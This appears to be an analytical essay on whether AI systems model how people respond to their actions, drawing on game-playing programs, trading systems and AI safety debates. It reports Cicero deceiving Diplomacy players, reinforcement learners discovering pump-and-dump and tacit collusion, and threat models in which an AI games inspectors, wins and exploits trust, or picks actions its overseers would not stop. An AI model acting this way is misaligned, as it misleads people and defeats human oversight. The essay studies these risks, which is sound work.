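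Past wins can't rule out that an opponent will adapt. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, compare an opponent who never changes with one who plays identically for *n* games and then adapts. The first *n* results are the same against both, so no number of wins shows that a strategy will work next time. They also replayed 21 people's games of rock, paper, scissors against a learning bot, with their procedure replacing the person after round 100. The procedure looked for a strategy that would still win the next round at least 55% of the time. It found one in 8.8% of replays when it had up to 80 rounds to practise, and in 1.6% when it had up to 200. In the longer version, its first check took 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy.

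Lyu and Xu mention two compromises between equilibrium and exploitation. "Safe" exploitation takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the equilibrium payoff on average. It would not help against Dan, because he loses nothing by calling too rarely against the equilibrium strategy. Libratus, which beat professionals at no-limit poker, worked out new responses between sessions to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. The program used data about people to choose which situations to study, but it didn't need to predict how often those players would call or fold.

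Reasoning about responses and modelling people are therefore separate properties. The equilibrium strategy comes from reasoning about responses without modelling any person, while the program that counts Ann's moves models her but doesn't reason about her responses. In a paired-action test, the replies an equilibrium program calculates would change with its actions, but only a comparison with real players would show that these replies aren't good predictions of what people do.

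### Chess: predicting a mistake and setting a trap

An ordinary chess engine resembles the poker program in this respect, because it looks for moves that are good against the best replies it can find. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which instead predicts the move a person will make. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, but was trained on human games. Its developers could adjust it to predict the moves of players at a particular skill level. They also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make a large mistake.

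According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia correctly predicts more than half of people's moves, although a player has over 30 possible moves on average. The paper also tested whether Maia still resembled people in unfamiliar positions that arose when it shared a side with another program. Maia kept most of the human biases the researchers looked for, such as favouring captures and checks, but it didn't avoid backward moves as people tend to. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), takes both players' skill as input and predicts moves better than the original, with the largest improvement on serious mistakes. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) uses Maia as its baseline and reports a 25% improvement.

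Maia predicts the move a person would make from the position on the board, which reflects both players' past moves. When it plays, it makes that move. It doesn't predict how the opponent would reply to each move it could make. But someone could get that prediction by giving it the position that would follow a candidate move. A chess program could use those predictions to set traps.

Such a program has two moves available. The solid move gives it an expected score of 0.55, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. The trap offers a pawn. If the opponent takes the pawn, the program's expected score is 0.90, and if the opponent finds the right reply it is 0.45. With *p* as the probability that the opponent takes the pawn, the trap is worth

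0.90p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.45p.

The trap is better than the solid move if *p* is above 0.22. If the program predicts a *p* of 0.40 for an amateur, the trap is worth 0.63, so the program sets it. If it predicts 0.05 for a master, the trap is worth about 0.47, so it plays the solid move. An ordinary engine assumes that both players will reply correctly, so it never sets this trap.

Traps may look more effective in the records than they are, because weak players probably set unsound traps more often than strong players do, and mostly against other weak players. Including both players' skill in the model, as Maia-2 does, should reduce this confounding.

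A program can win by inducing mistakes without having learned from people. It could assume that any opponent sometimes moves at random and steer towards positions with few good replies. To find out whether it uses predictions of people, a tester could tell it that a master is an amateur and see whether it sets a trap.

### Cooking together in Overcooked

Assuming that the other player will make the best move is much riskier in cooperation than in competition, because a partner's mistakes lower the program's score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games. In the competitive game, a program that plans for the person's best reply gets 3 points if the person makes that reply and 7 if they make a mistake. In the cooperative game, a program that plans for the person's best move gets 8 points if the person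 makes it and 1 if they don't.

The researchers tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate these players (behaviour cloning), then used reinforcement learning to train a cooking program with that network as its partner. Other programs learned only by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar programs.

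Sixty people then played with one of the three kinds of program. The program trained with the cloned player scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it did better with a human partner than two people did together. The programs trained without human data behaved rigidly. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one.

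The cloned player is a contingent model of a person's response to the program's actions, because its behaviour depends on the state of the kitchen, including where the program is and what it has put in the pot. But the clone never learns, while real people gradually worked out the programs' habits and adjusted to them. Carroll and colleagues think this is one reason the advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Their program had trained with a partner that never adapted, so it couldn't make use of people's adaptability.

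Like the chatbots trained on simulated users, the finished program may have only habits that suit the cloned player, without making any predictions. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that used a human model to choose each action. It worked well in simulation when the model exactly matched its partner, but got stuck in loops when the model differed slightly.

The cloned players became standard stand-ins for people. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses them, and cites later studies that found them realistic in three kitchens, the same three in which the 2019 clones had played about as well as an average person. The clones did much worse in the other two kitchens, so a program's success with them there would be weak evidence that it would succeed with people.

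Later work challenged the idea that cooperation requires human data. Carroll and colleagues had already considered whether training on a wide enough variety of situations could make up most of the difference. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program called CoMeDi on a variety of conventions for sharing the work. In one kitchen, with 25 participants, CoMeDi was the only one of four programs to exceed the average score people got with an expert human partner. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

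Varied training partners don't cover everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who prefers making tomato soup although onion soup would do. A program trained with a pool of skilled artificial partners ignored the player's tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. None of its training partners had preferred tomatoes. A newer program, *CooT* (2025), adapts to its partner during the game using what it has seen of their play. This helps with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't by itself make the program's human model contingent.

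### Cicero and negotiation

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, had to predict how people would respond to what it said. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, with no obligation to keep their promises, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once.

Meta's researchers trained a network on games between people to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. People in those games often made poor moves, so Cicero's planner adjusted the predictions towards moves that served each player better. With τ(m) as the predicted probability that a person makes move *m*, and Q(m) as the move's value to that player, the adjusted probability is

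π(m) ∝ τ(m) × exp(Q(m)/λ).

The number λ sets how closely the planner keeps to human behaviour. If people in Russia's position attack 20% of the time and otherwise keep the peace, the odds of an attack are 0.25. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to Russia than keeping the peace and λ is 0.1, the odds become 0.25 × e = 0.68, or a probability of about 40%. A very large λ leaves the prediction at 20%, the same as a pure imitator's. A very small λ makes an attack almost certain, as in a chess engine, which assumes the opponent will play the best reply. Cicero recalculated these probabilities for all the players and chose a move that would do well against the predicted moves.

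A language model then drafted messages consistent with Cicero's planned moves and its predictions of the other player's moves. Before sending a draft, Cicero estimated how the message would change everyone's moves, and rejected it if those changes made the plan less valuable. For example, Cicero might plan to take a province from France. If it estimated that France would leave the province open with probability 0.7 after a friendly message, but only 0.2 after one that mentioned the plan, it would reject the second message. Cicero therefore chose what to say using a model of human behaviour that was learned from people and contingent on candidate messages.

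In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results don't show that it won by persuasion. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games, with over 200 hours of human play, and separated messages about tactics from other conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was weak at deception and persuasion. The researchers attribute its success to strategy.

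Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to, but *AI Deception* (2023) argues that it deceived them, and gives examples from its games. Playing as France, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute breakdown, it claimed to have been on the phone with a girlfriend.

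These examples are not equally good evidence of planned deception. Cicero revised its plans during conversations, so a promise it later broke could have matched its plan when it sent the message. Comparing the promise with the plan at that moment would show whether it did. The girlfriend did not exist, but a language model trained on players' chat could produce such an excuse without predicting its effect. The filter could mislead people by rejecting messages that revealed an attack, even if every message it let through was true. Cicero's messages are enough to show that it deceived people if any false or misleading message counts as deception, but showing that it planned to create a false belief also requires the records of its plans.

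More recent AI Diplomacy players don't need Cicero's special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiation. Even small models could finish games, and larger ones generally did better. The paper reports well-timed betrayals and long-term planning, and found that some models, such as Kimi-K2, changed their behaviour against stronger opponents. But the main opponents were two small language models, so success against them doesn't show that a model can predict people. A well-timed betrayal also doesn't show that a model predicted the victim's reaction, because it could have learned when players usually attack by training on accounts of Diplomacy games.

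### Classifying the programs

In the table, "learned from people" includes learning from the current opponent during play. "Used to choose" means the program uses its predictions of the other player to pick its own actions.

| Program | Predictions learned from people? | Vary with candidate actions? | Used to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of Ann's moves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program that beats Ben, and the eight bots that played students | Yes | No, only with past moves | Yes |
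| Program that looks ahead against Cleo | Yes | Yes, for the next round | Yes |
| Gemini and GPT 5.1 at rock, paper, scissors | No, from bots | Not in the programs that best describe their play | Yes |
| Cepheus | No | Yes, as replies in self-play | Yes, while computing its strategy |
| Poker program that exploits Dan | Yes | With the size of a bet, if it records this, but not with how often it bluffs | Yes |
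| Ordinary chess engine | No | Yes, as best replies | Yes |
| Maia | Yes | Only if someone enters the position after a candidate move | No, it plays the move it predicts for a person in its place |
| Chess program that sets traps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overcooked program trained with copies of itself | No | Its training partner reacted to it | In training; unknown afterwards |
| Overcooked program trained with a cloned player | Yes | Yes, in the cloned player | In training; unknown afterwards |
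| Overcooked planner with a cloned player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cicero | Yes | Yes, including with its messages | Yes |
| Language models at Diplomacy | Probably, from text | Not tested | Not tested |

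## Worked example: trading systems and the people they trade against

A trading system receives only orders and prices, so it can seldom identify who is on the other side of its trades. The other party could be a pension fund, someone at home with a phone, or another program. If the system has a model of human behaviour, that model describes a mix of people and programs.

Take three systems that trade the same company's shares:

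- The *forecaster* predicts tomorrow's price from past orders, and buys a few shares when it expects a rise.
- The *planner* has to buy a large number of shares for a pension fund, and times its purchases so that they raise the price as little as possible.
- The *influencer* places orders to change what other traders do, and profits from the change.

| System | What it predicts | Human model | What it would do if nobody reacted to its orders |
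|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The price, whatever it buys itself | Non-contingent | The same as now |
| Planner | The price under each possible buying schedule | Contingent, and used to choose | Buy the same number of shares, but all at once |
| Influencer | How others will respond to each order, if it predicts anything | Contingent, or only a habit that has made money | Stop placing those orders |

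The forecaster makes marginal predictions, which are accurate enough only while it trades too few shares to move the price.

The planner and the influencer could use the same predictions, but they have different goals. A tester can therefore tell them apart by switching off other traders' reactions in a simulation. The planner would still buy its shares, while the influencer would have no reason to trade.

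### Why an order moves the price

Buying tends to push a price up and selling tends to push it down, which traders call price impact. The best-known explanation is a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. As Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describe it, a speculator who knows what an asset is worth trades alongside "noise traders", whose orders are random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price. Heavy buying could mean that someone knows the asset is worth more, so the market maker raises the price:

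p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

Here p₀ is the price everyone expects before trading, x is the speculator's order, u is the noise traders' total order, which averages zero, and λ (Kyle's lambda) is how far each share bought moves the price.

If the asset is worth v, the speculator earns an average of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is highest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ. Suppose p₀ is £100, v is £104 and λ is £0.01. The speculator buys 200 shares at an average price of £102 and earns £400. A speculator that ignored λ would expect to earn £4 on every share, however many it bought. If it ordered 400 shares, it would push the price to £104 and earn nothing. Here λ is a contingent human model consisting of a single number.

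### Planning a large order

In 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss worked out how to split a large order over time. In their framework, as Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, set it out, an order has a temporary impact, which raises only the price that the buyer pays for that order, and a permanent one, which also raises the price of everything bought later. Buying slowly reduces the temporary impact, but it gives the price more time to move against the buyer for unrelated reasons. The planner therefore minimises

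expected cost + w × variance of the cost,

where w is how much it dislikes risk.

Suppose the planner has to buy 1,000 shares. Buying n shares in one minute adds £0.001n to the price it pays for each of them, and the market price wanders by about £0.10 a minute. Leaving permanent impact aside, its options include these:

| Schedule | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Total if w = 0.01 | Total if w = 0.02 |
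|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | £1,000 | £0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 shares a minute for 2 minutes | £500 | £50 | 525 | 550 |
| 100 shares a minute for 10 minutes | £100 | £169 | 385 | 670 |

Of these three schedules, a planner with w = 0.01 selects the ten-minute one and a planner with w = 0.02 selects the two-minute one. Both planners compare whole schedules, so the a in do(a) is a policy.

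The planner's predictions may hold only for the way it has traded so far. If it buys 100 shares every minute, other traders may notice the pattern and buy ahead of it. Each purchase would then cost more, even though it is no larger than before.

### The square-root rule

Kyle's formula makes the impact proportional to the size of the order. Real markets behave this way for small orders, according to *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo stock exchange. For large orders that traders split into pieces, the impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size:

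cost = Yσ√(Q/V).

The cost is a percentage of the price. Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Y is a constant that researchers fit to data.

Take Y = 1 and σ = 2%, and suppose the forecaster correctly predicts that the price will rise by 0.30%. An order for 1% of daily volume costs

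2% × √0.01 = 0.20%,

so it makes a profit of 0.10%. An order for 10% of daily volume costs

2% × √0.10 = 0.63%,

so it loses 0.33%. (This ignores the cost of selling the shares afterwards.) If the market trades £100 million of the shares a day, the smaller order earns £1,000 and the larger one loses about £33,000. Orders break even at 2.25% of daily volume, and the total profit is highest at 1%.

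These figures somewhat overstate the cost. As *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) makes clear, the rule describes the price change between an order's first and last trades. The early trades happen before most of that change. If the price follows the square-root curve as the order fills, the average cost is two thirds of the final impact. The smaller order then costs 0.13% and the larger one 0.42%, so the larger one still loses money.

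*Co-impact* (2018) finds that the rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the volume traded, which just covers both orders here. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that, for the rule to work, traders must fill the order neither too fast nor too slowly.

### Whether a price-response curve is a model of people

The square-root rule predicts the combined effect of what everyone else in the market does after an order. Some of those traders are people, so the rule is partly a contingent model of people, but it can't predict what any one person will do. It also can't show how much of the response comes from people, because a program that raises its asking price has the same effect as a person who does.

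Researchers also disagree about what the curve measures. In Kyle's model, the price moves because someone infers something from the orders. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) contrasts this with the view that the market's reaction to orders is purely statistical and information plays little part. It reports no consensus on why the square-root rule holds.

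One theory explains the price rise without anyone interpreting the order. Suppose the number of shares for sale at each price rises in proportion to that price's distance above the current price. To push the price up by a distance d, a buyer has to buy all the shares on offer up to d, and their total is proportional to d². The price rise is therefore proportional to the square root of the order's size. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents its results from the Tokyo exchange as evidence for a mechanical origin of this kind. People still decided where to offer their shares, but on this account the curve would reflect those earlier decisions more than their reactions to the buyer.

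The cause hardly matters for planning as long as the curve is right. It matters more for judging whether the planner could manipulate people, because a curve that predicts the cost of an order doesn't show which traders the order could mislead.

### Why replaying recorded markets hides the response

Most professional investors test a strategy in simulation before they risk money. The most common method is market replay, or backtesting, in which the strategy trades against recorded prices. A simple replay fills every order at the recorded price, so it shows a gain of 0.30% on both of the forecaster's orders. For the larger order, it shows a profit of £30,000 instead of a loss of about £33,000, and it would show a higher profit if the order were larger.

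The people in a recording have already acted, so they do the same thing whatever the strategy does. Replay therefore can't be used for the last step of the paired-action test, which compares predictions with how people actually respond. A tester can still use replay to find out whether the planner's model is contingent, but not whether the model's predictions are right.

Replay can also make a manipulative system look harmless. If the influencer buys to attract other buyers, no recorded trader will follow, and its strategy will seem to lose money. A system trained only in a simple replay also gets no reward for influencing anyone, so it can't learn to do so from that training.

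Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared a better kind of replay with an interactive simulation. Their replay used an hour of real orders to rebuild the order book, the list of all outstanding offers to buy and sell, so it captures the immediate effect of using up the best offers. In their example, 200 shares are for sale at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. Buying 200 shares costs $585.94 each, but buying all 900 costs an average of $586.30 each.

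They then added orders for twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders were replayed unchanged.

In the interactive simulation, 100 simple programs traded with each other, choosing at random whether to buy or sell and basing their offers on noisy estimates of the share's value. Balch and colleagues ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so any difference between the two runs was an effect of the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The order had used up offers near the current price. It had also changed how many shares the other programs held, and therefore what they were willing to pay.

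The simulation shows that a lasting price response doesn't require people, since every trader in it was a simple program. It doesn't show how large the response would be in a real market, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the programs reacted. Balch and colleagues don't claim that either method is clearly better, though they say the lasting change fits existing models of impact more closely. They also point out that no one can rerun a real market to see what would have happened without an order.

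### Measuring the response in a real market

A trading firm can measure the average response by withholding some of its planned orders at random. Its records alone are misleading because the firm buys when it expects the price to rise. Suppose it places the order for 1% of daily volume whenever it predicts a rise of 0.30%. If none of the order's impact has faded a day later, the price will be up by about 0.50%, and a model that omits the forecast will attribute the whole rise to the order.

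The experiment takes many orders because prices also move for other reasons. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes that this random movement is much larger than the average impact. With daily volatility of 2%, estimating an impact of 0.20% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 12,000 orders placed and 12,000 withheld. A firm that trades the shares of 100 companies a day could collect these 24,000 observations in about a year, if the companies' share prices moved independently.

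In some newer simulators, developers try to model the market's response by training a neural network on records of real orders instead of writing rules for each trader. The network generates each order from the ones before it, including any placed by the strategy under test, so the simulated market can react to that strategy.

Like other sequence models, such a network could treat a test order as a sign of the good news that often prompts heavy buying, and generate more buying than the order itself would cause. Reproducing the square-root rule doesn't rule this out, because researchers usually estimate the rule from orders that traders had reasons to place. A better check is to compare the simulated response with the market's response to the firm's randomised orders.

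### Learning to push the price

Some traders make money by *spoofing*, which means placing large orders they intend to cancel, so that others see false demand or supply and move the price. A federal jury in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia in 2015 of spoofing with programs he had commissioned, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Coscia chose the strategy himself, but a learning system could find a manipulative strategy without anyone asking for one. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where the permanent price impact of an order is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.1, so an order 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far.

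Suppose a program buys one unit in each of 20 steps, and each purchase lifts the price by 1. It buys at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19 above the starting price, an average of 9.5. It then sells all 20 units at once at 20 above the starting price, and makes

20 × (20 − 9.5) = 210

before temporary costs. Those costs grow with the square of each order, so the strategy pays only if the orders are small. Traders call this pattern *pump and dump*.

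The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning program for 500 practice runs of 21 steps each. It had to begin and end each run with no shares, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last step. In 1,000 new simulations, it made a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low or moderate. When volatility was high, its profit was indistinguishable from zero.

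They compared this with a method that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the numbers in it from simulated orders. With 500 orders, its estimates were so poor that it lost money on average at every level of volatility. With 5,000, it made more than the learning program when volatility was low, but less when volatility was moderate. An explicit contingent model can therefore be less useful than trial and error when data are scarce.

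One of the learning program's networks chose orders and another estimated how much reward would follow. No part of the program predicted how the price would respond. A fixed formula set the price, so there was no one in the market to manipulate. The program bought first because of how the researchers had written the reward, and when they reversed the sign of one term, it sold first. The experiment shows that training can reward pump and dump, but not that the program had a model of other traders.

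The earlier studies that Tsaknaki and colleagues summarise have similar limits. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. But the published version gave the learner manipulative actions to choose from, so it shows when manipulation is profitable, not whether a system would invent it. In a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta, the system came closer to manipulating other traders. The market contained simulated trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful of many strategies, found a way to pump and dump in this market. But the winning strategy need not predict what the trend followers will do.

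### Learning to hold back together

Learning systems can also come to exploit each other's reactions. Suppose two speculators in Kyle's model both know that the asset is worth £104, with p₀ still at £100 and λ at £0.01. If they act together and buy 100 shares each, the average price is £102 and each earns £200. But if one buys 100, the other does better by buying 150, which earns it £225 and leaves the first with £150. When each buys the best amount given what the other does, both buy about 133 and earn about £178.

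Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, yet in a wide range of simulated markets they learned to trade less than competing speculators would, and earned more. The researchers call this collusion and trace it to two mechanisms.

Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

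new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. The program usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random, less often over time. The situation includes the asset's value now, and its value and price in the previous period.

When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news about the asset's value, prices reveal how aggressively the programs have been trading. At first the programs all trade aggressively, and their profits fall. Occasional random trials then show that holding back is more profitable after the price has moved only moderately. They all hold back in that situation, so the price moves moderately again and the pattern continues. After a large price move, they all return to aggressive trading, which punishes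 whoever caused the move, although no one designed it to.

When prices are noisier, or few investors ignore such news, the programs hold back for a different reason. Suppose a program values aggressive trading at 10 and cautious trading at 9, which are the true averages. Take α = 0.1 and ignore future profits. One unlucky loss of 20 lowers the value of aggressive trading to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

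so the program switches to cautious trading and may never try the aggressive kind again. A lucky profit of 40 would raise the value to 13, but the program would then keep trading aggressively and learn that this was too high. Only the mistakes that favour caution last. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

The two mechanisms produce similar profits and do similar harm to the market, but only the first depends on how others react. A tester could tell them apart by giving one program a false record of a large price move in the previous period. A program that punishes should trade aggressively, while one that has given up on aggressive trading should carry on as before. Changing ρ during training would also help, because the first kind of collusion becomes stronger as programs give more weight to future profits, while the second hardly changes.

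Even the first mechanism is weak evidence of a model of other traders. Each entry in the table combines a program's own profit with the value of what follows. It therefore reflects the others' reactions, but two different reactions that led to the same profits would produce the same entry. The others were copies of the same kind of program, together with simulated investors and a market maker that followed fixed procedures. The programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, and human traders would probably have changed their strategies long before that.

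In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". He asked how there could be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results and acknowledge that the second mechanism might not count under a narrower definition. Brown's objection is about what to call the behaviour, and it does not affect their finding that the programs traded less and earned more.

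Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found something similar in programs that set prices. In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, Colliard explains that these programs stop exploring too soon and settle on prices that seem the most profitable but are not competitive. Dou and colleagues note that the programs in that research keep no record of past situations. The programs therefore can't punish a rival for its last move, and they set high prices out of habit.

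### When AI traders understand people better than people understand them

The economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026. He argues that AI could create "asymmetric understanding", in which AI systems learn how people think and respond while people can't reliably anticipate the systems. He describes the paper as speculative, concentrates on extreme scenarios, and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

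His definition of understanding resembles the distinction between contingent and non-contingent models. A model may forecast a market well as long as the rules stay the same, but fail to predict what would happen if a central bank changed its policy. People adjust to the new policy, so relationships in the old data no longer hold. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Brunnermeier expects AI traders to make it worse, because they adapt faster than people and no one can infer their goals well enough to predict how they will adapt.

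On collusion, he cites Dou and colleagues to support the claim that AI traders could run pump-and-dump schemes together undetected. Their main result doesn't show this, because their programs profit by trading less and keeping their effect on the price small, whereas pumping requires pushing the price up. He also cites research in which Q-learning programs coordinated more than large language models, which behaved in more varied and unpredictable ways. Results from Q-learning may therefore not carry over to trading systems built on language models.

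One of his proposed remedies is to make it harder for traders to see who has stopped colluding, for example by clearing trades in batches at random times. This could weaken collusion that depends on punishment, but it might do little about programs that have wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading, since Dou and colleagues found that the collusion such programs produce increases with more noise trading.

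Brunnermeier's central-bank scenario involves a much more specific human model than a price-response curve. A central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data. An AI trader could use them to predict how a few officials would respond to trouble in the market, then take positions that would leave those officials little choice but to rescue the market. The trader would have to choose its positions using a contingent model of the officials. Brunnermeier presents this as a possibility to prepare for and reports no system that has done it. A tester could check for this behaviour by changing the response that a trading system expects from the bank and seeing whether its positions change.

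## What the distinction tells us about catastrophic risk

Some AI safety researchers worry that a future AI system far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, for example by permanently taking control away from them. If its overseers saw this coming, they could try to switch it off. But if the system could predict how they would respond to each possible action, it could choose actions they wouldn't stop. Contingent models make this kind of prediction, so they could make a catastrophe harder to prevent, but several of the best-known arguments against human models apply to non-contingent ones too.

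### Arguments against giving AI systems human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for caution in 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their first argument is about audits. Suppose engineers aren't sure that an AI system is safe, so they test it by having it design a transit network for an imaginary city, and inspectors check the result. If 80% of its designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, an approved design is good with probability

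(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95.

A second system produces good designs equally often, but it also knows what the inspectors look for, so they approve 90% of its bad designs as well. An approved design from this system is good with probability

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.80,

which is what the engineers knew before the inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark says less about what the student knows.

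A list of the features the inspectors approved in the past would be enough for the second system, which doesn't need a model of how to change their minds. That list is the same whatever the system does. If the system uses it to predict the verdict on each design it could submit, its model of the verdict is contingent, but its model of the inspectors' standards still isn't. A system trained only to imitate approved designs might not predict verdicts at all, and its bad designs could still pass inspection. The audit argument therefore applies to fixed models of what people approve of. How far it applies is a matter of degree, because any system whose designs suit people must contain some information about them.

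Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that a good psychological model would make it much easier for a system to manipulate people, hide its activity or break into secure computers. They say it could reveal what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook, and how they might respond to different behaviour from the system. Only the last of these requires a contingent model. For example, a system could choose a time to break in when nobody is watching using only a forecast of when the guards go home.

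They also worry about bugs. If a system models what people value and a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, the system could pursue the opposite of those values. The same mistake in a system that only solves puzzles would probably do less harm. They are also concerned that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger list side effects of research that would help AI systems understand people. A system that learns people's preferences could satisfy them in the short term to gain trust, then exploit that trust later. One that infers people's beliefs could absorb much of what humanity knows, removing one of the main barriers to its becoming too powerful to stop. It could also work out what to show or tell someone to convince them of something false. Detailed models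 of human thinking could, in principle, let a system manipulate all of human society towards a goal.

| Concern | Does it require a contingent model? | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors approve bad designs | No | What inspectors have approved before |
| The system avoids being noticed | Not always | When nobody is watching |
| A bug makes the system act against people's values | No | What people value |
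| The system absorbs human knowledge | No | What people believe |
| A simulated person suffers | No | Enough about a person to simulate one in detail |
| The system plans a deception | Yes | What someone would believe after each thing it could say |
| The system plans to win trust and exploit it | Yes | How trust would change with its behaviour |

An auditor who found that a system's model of human behaviour was non-contingent could therefore worry less about the last two rows, but not about the others.

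### How close modelling is to manipulation

According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the range of systems developers could build, so the claim is that a small change, such as a bug, could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

A commenter on the essay objected with the example of a police data scientist. Detectives waste time on crimes they never solve, so the data scientist wants to train a simple statistical model on past cases to predict which new cases they will solve. The commenter asked whether anyone would oppose this because the model is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

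The model in this example is a long way from planning a crime. It makes one prediction for each crime that has already happened, and it can't commit any. To turn it into a planner, someone would have to use it to score thousands of possible crimes, pick the one detectives were least likely to solve, and connect the model to something that could carry it out. Information about people is therefore not enough to bring a system close to manipulating them.

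Garrabrant later explained what he meant by "close" in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He still thought a system might change from modelling people to manipulating them, but his main concern was that an overseer who looked inside the system would find it hard to tell modelling from manipulation. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish a superintelligent system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing one that models people for a legitimate purpose from one trying to manipulate them.

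The loan chatbot in the section on voters and consumers shows why this could be hard. It predicted how likely a customer was to understand each of two explanations. A dishonest chatbot could predict how likely she was to believe each of two misleading explanations. An overseer who found only the two probabilities inside the network couldn't tell whether the chatbot was honest.

The police example is a weaker objection to this version of the argument, because an overseer can read every number in a simple statistical model and see that it does no planning. Nobody can yet check a large neural network for planning in this way.

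Garrabrant's solution is to allow a system to think about physics but not about people at all. The distinction between contingent and non-contingent models suggests a less restrictive rule, which would allow forecasts of what people do but not predictions of how they would respond to the system. This rule could work for a small program that has no input for its own actions. It would be very hard to enforce for a language model, because the model can predict the reply to any message that someone adds to a conversation.

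### Whether the task or the oversight matters more

Shah agreed that manipulation is hard to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether it is trained on human feedback. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if engineers grade its work, while a system that sells things has to learn about customers however its developers train it.

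Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Many safety proposals have people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answers are right, so the system learns what people consider good reasoning. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before the conversation. Using numbers he said he had made up, he suggested that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system but by only 1% in a sales system.

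Developers of a physics system therefore have to choose between two risks. The system learns more about them if they judge its reasoning, but if they judge only its results, it has to find its own way of reasoning, which could be so unfamiliar that nobody can check it. Garrabrant considered these risks too different to compare directly and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah preferred improving oversight, which he thought was far more likely to produce a useful and safe system.

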